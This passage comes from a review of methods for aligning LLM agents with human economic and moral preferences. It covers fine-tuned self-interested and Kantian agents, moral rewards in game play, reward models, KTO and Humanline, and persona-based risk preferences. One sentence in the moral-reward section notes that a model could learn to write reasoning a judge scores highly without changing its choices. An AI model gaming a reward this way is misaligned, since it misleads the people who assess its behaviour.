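Chen and colleagues write that both trained agents are more coherent than the untrained model, in the sense that their moves are best responses to their beliefs about others. The self-interested agent's opening move in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test. When the payoffs are 90, 45, 15 and 10, the agent estimates that 50% of second movers repay cooperation and 47% answer defection with cooperation. By those estimates, it should expect

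0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 10 = 27.5

points from cooperating and

0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 ≈ 50

from defecting, yet it always cooperates. Defecting is also the better opening move in the other five games, given the agent's own estimates. For untrained GPT-4o, cooperating first was the self-interested choice in three of the six games, given what it expected of others. On this decision, training made the model less coherent by the standard of self-interest.

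The claim is better supported across all seven decisions in the table. The self-interested agent chose the move with the higher expected points, given its stated beliefs, 69% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. However, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% without any such fine-tuning. A developer who wants a self-interested agent may therefore do better to choose a different model than to fine-tune GPT-4o.

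The agents' stated beliefs may not be predictions of what other players will do. The test prompt includes sample answers to show the format, and the first one for the prisoner's dilemma contains three estimates of 50%. The self-interested agent may have copied this sample, since its own estimates averaged 50%, 50% and 46%, although every training example had used 33%, 28% and 11%. The moral agent usually estimated about 90%, 90% and 10%, which is much closer to its own plan than to people's behaviour. Training may have made the agent worse at distinguishing what others will do from what would happen if they acted as it does.

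The agent's first move is also better than its beliefs imply. Against the Tilburg subjects' actual responses to each set of payoffs, cooperating first would have earned more than defecting in four of the six games, though in one of them by only a tenth of a point. But the agent cooperated first in all six games, so this result doesn't show that it adjusted its choice to the payoffs.

### What the re-estimated parameters show

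Lu and colleagues then fitted the Tilburg formula to the trained agents' choices, as they had done for GPT-4o. Because they knew which parameters had generated the training data, they could compare the estimates with the targets:

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Self-interested agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0 | not set |
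| Self-interested agent, estimate | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Moral agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | not set |
| Moral agent, estimate | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The moral agent's Kantian weight moved most of the way to its target, but the agent kept much of GPT-4o's guilt. The self-interested agent's guilt fell by almost two-thirds, but its Kantian weight moved away from its target. This agent ended with about as much guilt as the Tilburg subjects, whose guilt was estimated at 0.24, and a higher Kantian weight than theirs.

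These estimates describe the self-interested agent poorly. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 80, 75, 30 and 20, an agent with the estimated guilt and Kantian weight would usually repay cooperation. The real agent never repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it often gave money back in the trust game. Because one set of parameters is fitted to both games, the estimates are averages that match its behaviour in neither. A shift in the parameters towards the target is therefore weak evidence that training worked, unless the developer also compares the agent's choices in each game with those the formula prescribes.

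### Telling instead of training

Persona prompts are short instructions about what kind of agent a model should be, and they require almost no resources compared with fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues tried two with GPT-4o. In the first, they told it to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible for itself. In the second, they told it to consider both its own points and whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other participant acted the same way.

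The self-interested prompt lowered first-move cooperation from 97% to 66%, but GPT-4o still cooperated in nearly every run after the opponent cooperated. After the opponent defected, it cooperated in 34% of runs, up from 2%. A self-interested player would not do this, because it loses between 5 and 20 points and only the opponent benefits. The moral prompt changed little except in the ultimatum game, where acceptance fell from 92% to 52%.

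Lu and colleagues conclude that such prompts change a model's surface behaviour without giving it the logic behind the decisions. They add that an instruction that works in one game may fail in another, where different considerations matter.

However, the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven. Each training example contained a formula, estimates of other people's behaviour and a worked solution, while the persona prompts contained none of these. The prompted model also had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room to calculate. The trained agents presumably faced the same limit, even though their training examples showed the calculation before the answer, so they too might have done better with more space.

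The sample answers in the test prompt may explain some of the strange results. The two samples for the prisoner's dilemma begin with 1|1|0 and 0|1|1. A model that copied the first in 66% of runs and the second in 34% would produce exactly the averages in the table for the self-interested prompt. The match is looser in individual games, and copying can't explain why the model refused offers under the moral prompt, since both samples for the ultimatum game accept the offer. Still, anyone repeating the experiment should vary the samples or leave them out.

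Lu and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate prompts might produce the desired behaviour, but regard this as hard-coding decision rules rather than alignment. A developer may care less about that distinction than about the result. A prompt with the formula, a few worked examples and room to calculate would be easy to test first, and anyone could read it. Manning and Horton's prompts for the 11–20 game carried over to new games, although their aim was to predict human behaviour and each prompt described a specific way of reasoning.

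### Moral rewards in the game itself

A developer can also let the agent play and reward it for moral behaviour as well as for points. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), which Lu and colleagues cite as work they build on, took this approach. Tennant's blog post of the same name (2024) presents the approach as a way to align agents without preference data. She argues that comparisons between outputs leave values implicit, so developers have to deduce them, whereas a written reward makes them explicit.

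The agents learn by playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, summarizes the reward as

payoff in the game + α × moral score of the action

where α sets how much morality counts and has nothing to do with envy. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes well-rewarded actions more likely and limits how far each update can change the model. It adjusts only small low-rank adapters, like those in Centaur.

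The way a developer writes the moral score determines what the agent learns. In the six Tilburg prisoner's dilemmas, a second mover gains between 5 and 45 points by defecting against someone who has cooperated. If the score deducted 20 points for this, the agent would repay cooperation in three games and defect in the other three. If the reward were the two players' total points, the agent would repay cooperation in five. *Homo moralis*, with κ at 0.5 and the beliefs used in training, repays it in four. All three rules could reasonably be called moral, and a developer who tested only one set of payoffs might not notice that they differ.

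Reinforcement learning doesn't require working out the right choice for each game in advance. The agent learns how others behave by playing against them, so nobody has to assume that 28% of people repay cooperation. But the agent adapts to whichever opponents it meets. Singh trained agents against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. A selfish player who thinks ahead also cooperates against such an opponent, so cooperation here doesn't prove that an agent has moral preferences. At payoffs of 80, 75, 30 and 20, steady cooperation earns 75 points a round, while steady defection earns 80 once and 30 from then on.

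Singh compared several rewards on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion and 9 billion weights, and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. One group of agents was rewarded only for points. A second also received a moral score for its actions, and a third received a score from another language model for its written moral reasoning. Singh tested them on 30 stories, with choices rated from 0 (best) to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. The largest model averaged 0.048 before training, 0.046 when rewarded only for points, 0.035 with the moral score for actions and 0.032 with the score for reasoning. The 9-billion version got slightly worse with every reward, going from 0.050 to between 0.067 and 0.083. Differences this small are weak evidence in a test with only 30 stories.

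Both moral rewards reduced the largest model's accuracy from 78% to 66.5% on 200 questions about whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Training on points alone left its accuracy at 77.5%, so the moral rewards seem to be responsible. The smaller models did not lose accuracy. Singh checked that the drop came from changed answers rather than replies that a program could not read. An agent can evidently become more cooperative in a game while its stated moral judgments agree less with the benchmark's answers.

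Rewarding the reasoning has its own risk, because the model can learn to write reasoning that the judging model scores highly without changing its choices. Singh notes that nobody had checked the judging model against human moral judgments. *MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to moral dilemmas instead of games. After 150 training steps, the model's choices on unfamiliar dilemmas had shifted towards utilitarian or deontological ethics, depending on which it was trained towards. Virtue ethics was harder to teach. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) have since turned to combining predefined moral rewards with learned reward models, in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*.

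## Reward models and loss functions built on findings about human choice

Moral rewards are hard to write by hand, so many developers train a reward model on human comparisons. This requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on the scores the model is trained to estimate. Most developers use the one Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and research on human choice suggests several ways to improve it.

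### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the logit choice rule with two options and a noise parameter of 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rule predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. The same share of Tilburg trustees kept the money when the payoffs were 80, 50, 30 and 20, so a reward model fitted to their choices would score keeping about one point above giving back.

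The model assumes that everyone shares one scale of value. Suppose two raters each prefer A by 2 points and a third prefers B by 6. If their choices follow the model's formula, A wins 88% of the first two raters' comparisons and almost none of the third's, or 59% overall. A reward model trained on the pooled choices ranks A first, although B's average score is two-thirds of a point higher. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) makes the general point that models trained on pooled choices, through a reward model or DPO, do not necessarily rank answers by their average value to people.

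The model also assumes that all raters are equally noisy on all questions, so a hurried guess counts as much as a careful judgment. And it cannot account for the effect of other available options on a choice.

### Varying the rater's rationality

Horter and colleagues relax the assumption of equal noise by multiplying the score difference by a rationality parameter:

σ(rationality × (r_A − r_B))

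This parameter is the inverse of the noise parameter in the logit choice rule, and a value of zero means a coin toss. Changing it for everyone at once achieves little, because halving the rationality and doubling every score gives the same predictions. Horter and colleagues therefore calculate it separately for each comparison:

rationality = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before the comparison loses much of its weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls.

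Suppose *k* is 10 and θ is 0.5. A comparison with a D of 0.2 gets a rationality of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. If the chosen answer currently scores one point more than the other, the first comparison affects training about 30 times as much as the second. D depends on which answer the person chose, so a comparison from someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps nearly full weight.

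The main experiment used questions about 29 cognitive biases, each with an unbiased and a biased answer. Horter and colleagues simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons, then used the resulting reward model to fine-tune Mistral 7B. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. This fell to 1.8% with a fixed rationality of 1 and rose to 67.6% with variable rationality. Assigning rationality at random did about as badly as fixing it, so the improvement depends on which comparisons are given less weight.

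The judge's accuracy therefore matters a lot. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with fixed rationality. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the difference was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples per bias to reverse the judge's scores where it tended to pick the wrong answer. When three-quarters of the labels are wrong, most of the useful information may come from the judge. A comparison with a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would show what the preference labels add.

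If the judge treated giving money back in a trust game as a bias, training would remove generosity from the data, and the developer might mistake this for noise reduction.

### What response times add

A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, which psychologists explain with drift-diffusion models. In these models, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. It drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the score difference *d*, with some random movement.

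Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with thresholds at +1 and −1. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2*d*), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The score difference also has a simple relationship to the average decision time:

d = (share choosing the better option − share choosing the worse one) / average time

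If *d* is 2, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time and take 0.48 units of time on average. If *d* is 3, they choose it 99.8% of the time and take 0.33 units. A researcher would need hundreds of choices to tell the two percentages apart, but the average times differ by almost a third. Response times therefore help most when preferences are so strong that nearly everyone makes the same choice.

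Preference datasets often have only one choice and one response time per pair, so a developer can't simply calculate these averages. Sawarni and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward model to get a rough score difference *r₀*, and predict the average time *t* for each pair. They then look for the score difference *r* that minimizes

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

on average, where Y is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and T is the recorded time. When *r₀* is close to *r*, the two terms containing *t* nearly cancel, so a small error in the predicted time does little harm.

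In their tests, this method recovered the scores more accurately than choices alone did. But the researchers simulated all the response times with the same drift-diffusion model. Even in the test with real images, a scoring model called PickScore supplied the preferences, and the researchers simulated the choices and times. The results show that the method works if people decide as the model assumes. With text, people may answer slowly only because they have more to read.

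Response times could also help when raters disagree. In the example with three raters, the third has the strongest preference and should answer in less than half the time the others take. But dividing the pooled choices by the pooled times would still rank A first, so the method has to allow for differences between raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives each rater a separate drift and estimates the average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must adapt to new raters from examples in its prompt. It proves that choices alone are not always enough, and that adding response times solves the problem if raters follow a drift-diffusion model.

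### More than two options

The logit choice rule also covers choices among several options, such as the plans in the Tilburg games. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Suppose three tickets score 2, 1 and 0, and the noise parameter is 1. The first ticket is the favourite with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

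Under the logit rule, the relative odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In Simonson and Tversky's pen experiment, the rule predicts that adding a worse pen would lower the elegant pen's share from 36% to about 35%, but the share rose to 46%. To fit both results, the elegant pen's score would have to rise by 0.45 when the worse pen is present. To learn this effect, a reward model would need the whole set of options as input, and a developer would need to train it on choices from varying sets.

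*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses Plackett–Luce differently, to rank comparisons by strength of preference. It sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to predict larger score differences for the faster ones. Ranking each annotator's comparisons separately avoids mistaking a fast reader for someone with strong preferences. An extra item with a fixed score of zero goes at the bottom of each ranking, which trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. With only one comparison in the ranking, the method is equivalent to Bradley–Terry.

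In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators and four judgments per comparison, and found that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. They suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

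Short games with a single key press should give less noisy response times than MultiPref did. A developer can check whether the times help by shuffling them within each participant and training again. If the reward model does as well with shuffled times, any improvement came from the method, not the times. Kaufmann and colleagues ran this kind of check in their simulations, and shuffling made the results clearly worse.

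### Prospect theory's formulas

The methods so far change how choices depend on scores. Other researchers have borrowed from prospect theory, which describes how people value outcomes and perceive probabilities. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated its formulas from people's certainty equivalents for money gambles. For a gain or loss of *x* dollars from the reference point, the median person's value function was

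x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

Gaining $100 therefore has a value of 58 and losing $100 a value of −129. The exponent makes each additional dollar matter less, and the factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion.

The weighting function turns a probability *p* into the weight that people give it:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, there is no distortion. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which imply that people give too much weight to small probabilities. When a gamble has several prizes, the function applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount, so the largest prizes tend to get too much weight.

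In the draw from 100 boxes, the formulas give the 10% chance of $25 a weight of 0.186 and a certainty equivalent of $3.70, well above the average payout of $2.50.

### From thumbs up and thumbs down to KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, applied the value function to language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each answer, with no second answer for comparison. The derivation has five steps:

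1. Replace dollars with a log ratio, L. This is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become twice as likely has an L of 0.69.
2. Set a reference point *z*, the average L over all the answers the model might give. To save time, the training program estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts, and replaces negative estimates with zero.
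3. Replace the power curve, which makes training numerically unstable, with σ. It has a similar S-shape, flattening out for large gains and large losses.
4. Give an answer with a thumbs up the value w₁ × σ(β(L − *z*)), and one with a thumbs down the value w₂ × σ(β(*z* − L)). The weights w₁ and w₂ replace the loss-aversion factor, and β, which has nothing to do with guilt here, controls how quickly the curve flattens.
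5. Subtract the value from the weight to get the loss.

With a weight of 1, the loss for a liked answer is 1 − σ(β(L − *z*)). Training makes that answer more likely, but if the model indiscriminately makes all its answers more likely, *z* rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

DPO instead uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with β × L as the score. Its loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β × (L of the preferred answer − L of the rejected answer))

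KTO and DPO treat surprising labels very differently. Suppose β is 0.1 and a liked answer has an L that is 50 below the reference point, perhaps because someone pressed the wrong button. In KTO, this answer affects training only about 1/38 as much as one at the reference point. In DPO, a pair whose preferred answer has an L 50 below that of the rejected answer has twice the effect of a pair with equal L values. Mistaken labels therefore have little effect in KTO, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the same may be true of difficult examples that the model needs.

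Neither loss is designed to reproduce the shares of people who make each choice. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by the human odds raised to the power 1/β. With the Tilburg trustees' choices, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of keeping by

(0.73 / 0.27)^10 ≈ 21,000

Even a model that initially gave back 86% of the time, as GPT-4o did, would then almost always keep. When people are almost evenly divided, the starting model can matter more than the data. For example, if 51% of people give back but the starting model keeps in more than about 60% of runs, the trained model will still usually keep. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can favour the minority's answer in this way, whereas a KTO update with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's answer.

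In experiments from 2024, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without supervised fine-tuning first, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on two, but the methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. GPT-4 judged the answers in these tests. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same data. It scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair, so the advantage doesn't come just from splitting each pair into two examples. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the liked answers and adjusted the loss weights to compensate.

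### Humanline and distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out the weighting function because people don't see the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore it in *Humanline*, assuming that people distort these probabilities the way they distort the odds of money gambles. They use this to explain why online training, in which the model keeps generating new answers for scoring, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers. They argue that new answers are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to produce.

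Any particular long answer is so improbable that w(*p*) is approximately *p*^γ, which can be calculated one token at a time. To imitate human perception, a training program could randomly reject tokens according to how their probability has changed since the reference model. Liu and colleagues replace the random rejection with fixed limits, which are faster and more stable. Their method makes two changes to an existing loss:

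- Clipping limits the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in most of their experiments.
- Syncing regularly replaces the reference model with a copy of the model from the previous training step.

The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's answers beat a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell gives the rate adjusted for answer length, followed by the unadjusted rate.

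| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% / 16.1% | 24.8% / 20.2% | 25.0% / 23.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% / 14.1% | 22.2% / 14.7% | 22.5% / 19.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% / 12.6% | 25.2% / 18.1% | 25.1% / 18.8% |

Humanline closes the gap between offline and online training for all three losses after the length adjustment, but without it, much of the gap remains for DPO and nearly all of it for KTO. Humanline training produced shorter answers than online training in all three cases, so the conclusion depends on whether the adjustment is fair. The practical benefit of Humanline is speed, since online GRPO took more than six times as long as the Humanline version. Results were worse when the training answers were very improbable under the starting model.

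Humanline also helped with maths. A small Qwen model normally did worse when it generated new answers 64 times less often during training. With Humanline, it still got 59.3% of test problems right, the same as with ordinary online training.

### Does the psychology do the work?

These losses use very little of what Tversky and Kahneman measured. KTO uses neither the exponent of 0.88 nor the loss-aversion factor of 2.25. By default it weights liked and disliked answers equally, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked answers up to 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones, the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Humanline replaces random rejection with fixed limits, which requires the constant derived from γ to grow without bound, although γ is between 0 and 1 in most people. The researchers then chose the limits by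 experiment, and a range of values worked about equally well.

The outcomes also differ. A gambler knows that she has won $25, but a reader doesn't know that training has made an answer twice as likely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to generated text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested parts of KTO by changing them one at a time. The table gives scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

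| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| No reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Curve that flattens only for gains, as in DPO | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Disliked answers weighted twice as much | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Liked answers weighted twice as much | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |

The S-shape and the reference point both help, as prospect theory would suggest. Weighting disliked answers twice as much as liked ones, which is close to human loss aversion, makes both scores worse. This is only an approximate test of loss aversion, because the weights depend on the label rather than on whether the answer is above or below the reference point.

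*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) adapted KTO to image generators and also found that an S-shaped curve worked better than one that was concave or convex throughout. A simpler explanation for both findings is that only the S-shaped curve flattens at both ends, which limits the influence of any single mislabelled example. Statisticians use bounded losses for this purpose without any theory of how people perceive gains and losses.

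DPO and PPO also count as "human-aware losses" in Ethayarajh and colleagues' terminology, and such losses did at least as well as two alternatives outside the category. The definition is broad, requiring a reference point and a value that never falls as the reward rises, but not loss aversion or an S-shape. One of the successful losses was a version of PPO that gave each preferred answer a reward of +1 and each rejected answer −1. It matched DPO on every model except the largest. These results suggest that the form of the loss matters a great deal, but not that it works because it resembles human perception.

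Humanline's ablation is harder to reconcile with the theory. Most of the improvement came from syncing, and without it the model did no better than with ordinary offline training. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by arguing that people's standards change as the model improves. Clipping, which represents distorted probabilities, was needed only to close the remaining gap. The success on maths problems also suggests a general benefit for training, since a program checks the answers without involving human perception. Liu and colleagues reply that the reasoning is still in human language.

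The best evidence for the psychological account is that KTO's advantage over DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when a language model did. A more direct test would measure how people value text. Researchers could ask how much readers would pay to get answers better than the ones they are used to, or to avoid worse ones, and fit a loss to those amounts. If the psychological account is right, the readers should prefer answers from a model trained with that loss to answers from a model trained with an equally bounded loss of a different shape. If they don't, developers can keep using KTO but drop the psychological explanation.

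If an agent chooses between real gambles, its developer can skip this translation from money to text and put prospect theory's formulas directly into the agent's utility function, using dollars as the outcomes. Such an agent would turn down $3 for a draw from the 100 boxes, because it values the draw at $3.70. An agent that maximizes average earnings would take the $3 and earn its user 50 cents more on average, but it is a worse model of a typical person than the prospect-theory agent.

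## Matching one person or one population

Most of the methods described so far try to match a typical person, but when people differ, there may be no such person. Suppose ten people each divide $10 with a stranger. Five keep everything and five give away half, so the average gift is $2.50, which nobody gave. An agent trained to minimize squared error will give $2.50, because its squared error is then 6.25 for each person, compared with an average of 12.5 if it copied either group. Yet an agent that copied one group would act as half the people did.

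Training on the probabilities of whole choices avoids the $2.50 gift, but the agent then picks one group's choice at random for each user. Asking each user one question would work better, because the answer would show which group she belongs to.

Real preferences can split in this way. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's. The scores fell mainly into two clusters, one cooperative and one self-interested.

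Switching to another model may not help users with unusual preferences. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave 100 people and six models three tasks: steering a drone, assessing patients and investing. Each participant rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act, so the researchers could compare choices made at the same perceived risk. People ranged from very cautious to aggressive, while the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clustered near the human average. However, six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people. Sun and colleagues suspect that alignment training averages over many people's feedback, but did not test this.

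### Risk attitudes guessed from a description

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to make a model's choices fit the person it acts for. They first had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, write 400 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. One describes a software engineer in Dubai who likes hiking and follows the stock market. Half of the personas are men and half are women, with ages spread evenly between 20 and 60.

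The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A model first labelled each persona as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The researchers then paired a statement that fitted the label with one that did not. For a risk-seeking persona, the preferred statement might be "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the rejected one might favour safe options. DPO made the trained models more likely to produce the fitting statement after that persona's description.

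The test used gambles, which did not appear in the training data. For a new set of personas, the model compared each gamble with seven sure amounts. One gamble offered a 30% chance of $200 and $100 otherwise. The point at which the model switched between the gamble and the sure amounts gave a certainty equivalent, and Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory's formulas to these equivalents. The table shows Llama's values before and after training for α (the exponent for gains), β (the exponent for losses) and λ (the weight on losses).

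| Persona's description | α | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk in gains and losses | 1.208 → 1.213 | 1.14 → 1.24 | 0.42 → 0.16 |
| Seeks risk in gains, avoids it in losses | 1.219 → 1.223 | 1.15 → 1.08 | 0.53 → 0.74 |
| Avoids risk in gains, seeks it in losses | 1.215 → 1.215 | 1.21 → 1.25 | 0.31 → 0.13 |
| Avoids risk in gains and losses | 1.220 → 1.212 | 1.19 → 1.12 | 0.32 → 0.55 |

OLMo's values moved in the same directions but by much less. Its λ changed by 0.03 to 0.05, and its α by about 0.0001. Neither model's score on a general knowledge test changed noticeably.

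Liu and colleagues call these results strong evidence that the method works, partly because β rose for personas who seek risk in losses and fell for those who avoid it. But in prospect theory, a higher β means less appetite for risk in losses. One example is the choice between a certain loss of $50 and a coin toss between losing $100 and losing nothing. Ignoring distorted probabilities, with a β of 0.88, the human median, the toss scores −29λ and the certain loss −31λ, so the toss is better. With a β of 1.24, the toss scores −152λ and the certain loss −128λ, so the certain loss is better. By this standard, β moved the wrong way for all four kinds of persona.

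The fitting formula, as printed, also compares the sure amount in dollars with the gamble's score, which should first be converted back into dollars. If the researchers' code does the same, the parameters lack their usual meaning, and it is safer to look at β and λ together. The score for losing $100 went from −80 to −47 for the personas who seek risk in both gains and losses, from −80 to −41 for those who seek it only in losses, and from −78 to −97 for those who avoid it throughout. All three changes fit the personas' descriptions. The score stayed at −106 for the personas who avoid risk only in losses. Training therefore probably changed how the model handled losses, but it had almost no effect on gains.

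The test was also easier than the intended use because the persona descriptions stated each person's risk attitude. One venture capitalist, for example, was described as "exceptionally cautious" about losses. The results show that the model acted on a stated attitude, but not that it could infer one from someone's job and hobbies.

A more basic problem is that the data include no human choices. Language models wrote the personas, the labels and the statements. Llama labelled 94.5% of the female personas and 24.5% of the male ones as risk-averse, and OLMo labelled 90% and 16%. Liu and colleagues cite research in which women are more risk-averse on average, but a difference in averages doesn't justify giving nearly every woman the same label. With Llama's labels, the preferred answer for 189 of the 200 female personas was a cautious statement, so the training could teach the model a stereotype.

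Before training, Llama's fitted parameters for male and female personas were almost the same, with an α of 1.22 for both. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure to reflect human differences, but a woman using an investment agent might prefer that it make the same choices for her as for a man. They do not report whether training made the male and female personas differ. A developer could check by changing only the name and pronouns in a description and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

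### Traits and choices from real people

Kitadai and colleagues gave each of their 1,000 agents the profile of a real survey respondent instead of an invented one. Each profile included the respondent's age, gender, country, reasoning-test score and 21 behavioural measures. The agents then played an ultimatum game with 100 coins, in which a refusal left both players with nothing. Without the profiles, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. People's acceptance rate rises more gradually with the offer, and the profiles moved the agents towards this pattern.

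The researchers measured the remaining difference with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other. The table gives the distances from human behaviour in hundredths.

| Model and role | No profile | 6 measures | 21 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude, responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
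| Gemini, responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

More information did not always help. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini took the full list of traits too literally and refused too many offers. Proposers generally improved less than responders, perhaps because a proposer also has to guess how the responder will react.

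Because the profiles and the human games came from different people, these distances compare populations, not individuals. To study individuals, Asano and colleagues had the same people do several tasks. Their dataset contains 261,551 decisions by 591 US residents. They assigned each person tasks from two of four categories, with three tasks in each category. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Psych-101 and afterward on the new data. The resulting model predicts a person's choices in one task from her choices in another.

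To measure how much a person's own record improves the predictions, Asano and colleagues also gave the trained model a different person's choices, or none at all. The table shows how much more probability the model gave to people's actual choices when it had the right person's record. The percentages are calculated from their reported losses.

| Tasks to predict | Gain over no record | Gain over another person's record |
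|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 4% | 2% |
| Risk and delay | 10% | 7% |
| Categories and estimates | 2% | 1% |
| Sharing and cooperation | 6% | 6% |

The gains are small, but they are largest for the preferences that matter most to an agent that spends or shares money. They are small partly because the model was also given the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting, so it could adapt to her even without the other record. However, the comparison may overstate the gains. The model had learned to rely on a matching record, so a missing or false one could hurt its predictions more than it would hurt those of a model trained without records. A second model trained only on task descriptions would be a fairer benchmark.

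Linked data helped less when the researchers left the task being predicted out of the linked-data training. The model still predicted behavior on nine of the twelve tasks better than the version trained only on Psych-101, usually by a small margin. It did worse on one-shot gambles and on the test of how people weigh their own payoff against another person's. On one learning task, its predictions also varied less from person to person than people's actual behavior did.

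An agent can also use a person's past choices in the prompt, without any training. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched customers' choices 52.4% of the time when it saw seven of each customer's own earlier choices. Showing every customer's agent the same fixed examples worked less well, although adding more of them helped. The benefit is clearer in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, where seeing a person's past choices raised agreement by 9 percentage points over knowing nothing about her.

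Personality scores may also help a model predict a person's choices. *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on people's psychometric profiles and their choices in strategic scenarios. The fine-tuned model predicted individual choices better than the original did, and about as well as leading models that were given people's Big Five personality scores. A developer with access to a leading model may therefore gain little from this kind of fine-tuning.

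### Countries and languages

An agent that cannot adapt to each user might still adapt to the country it works in. The Moral Machine is the largest source of evidence on how moral choices differ between countries. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare. Analyses usually include only the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.

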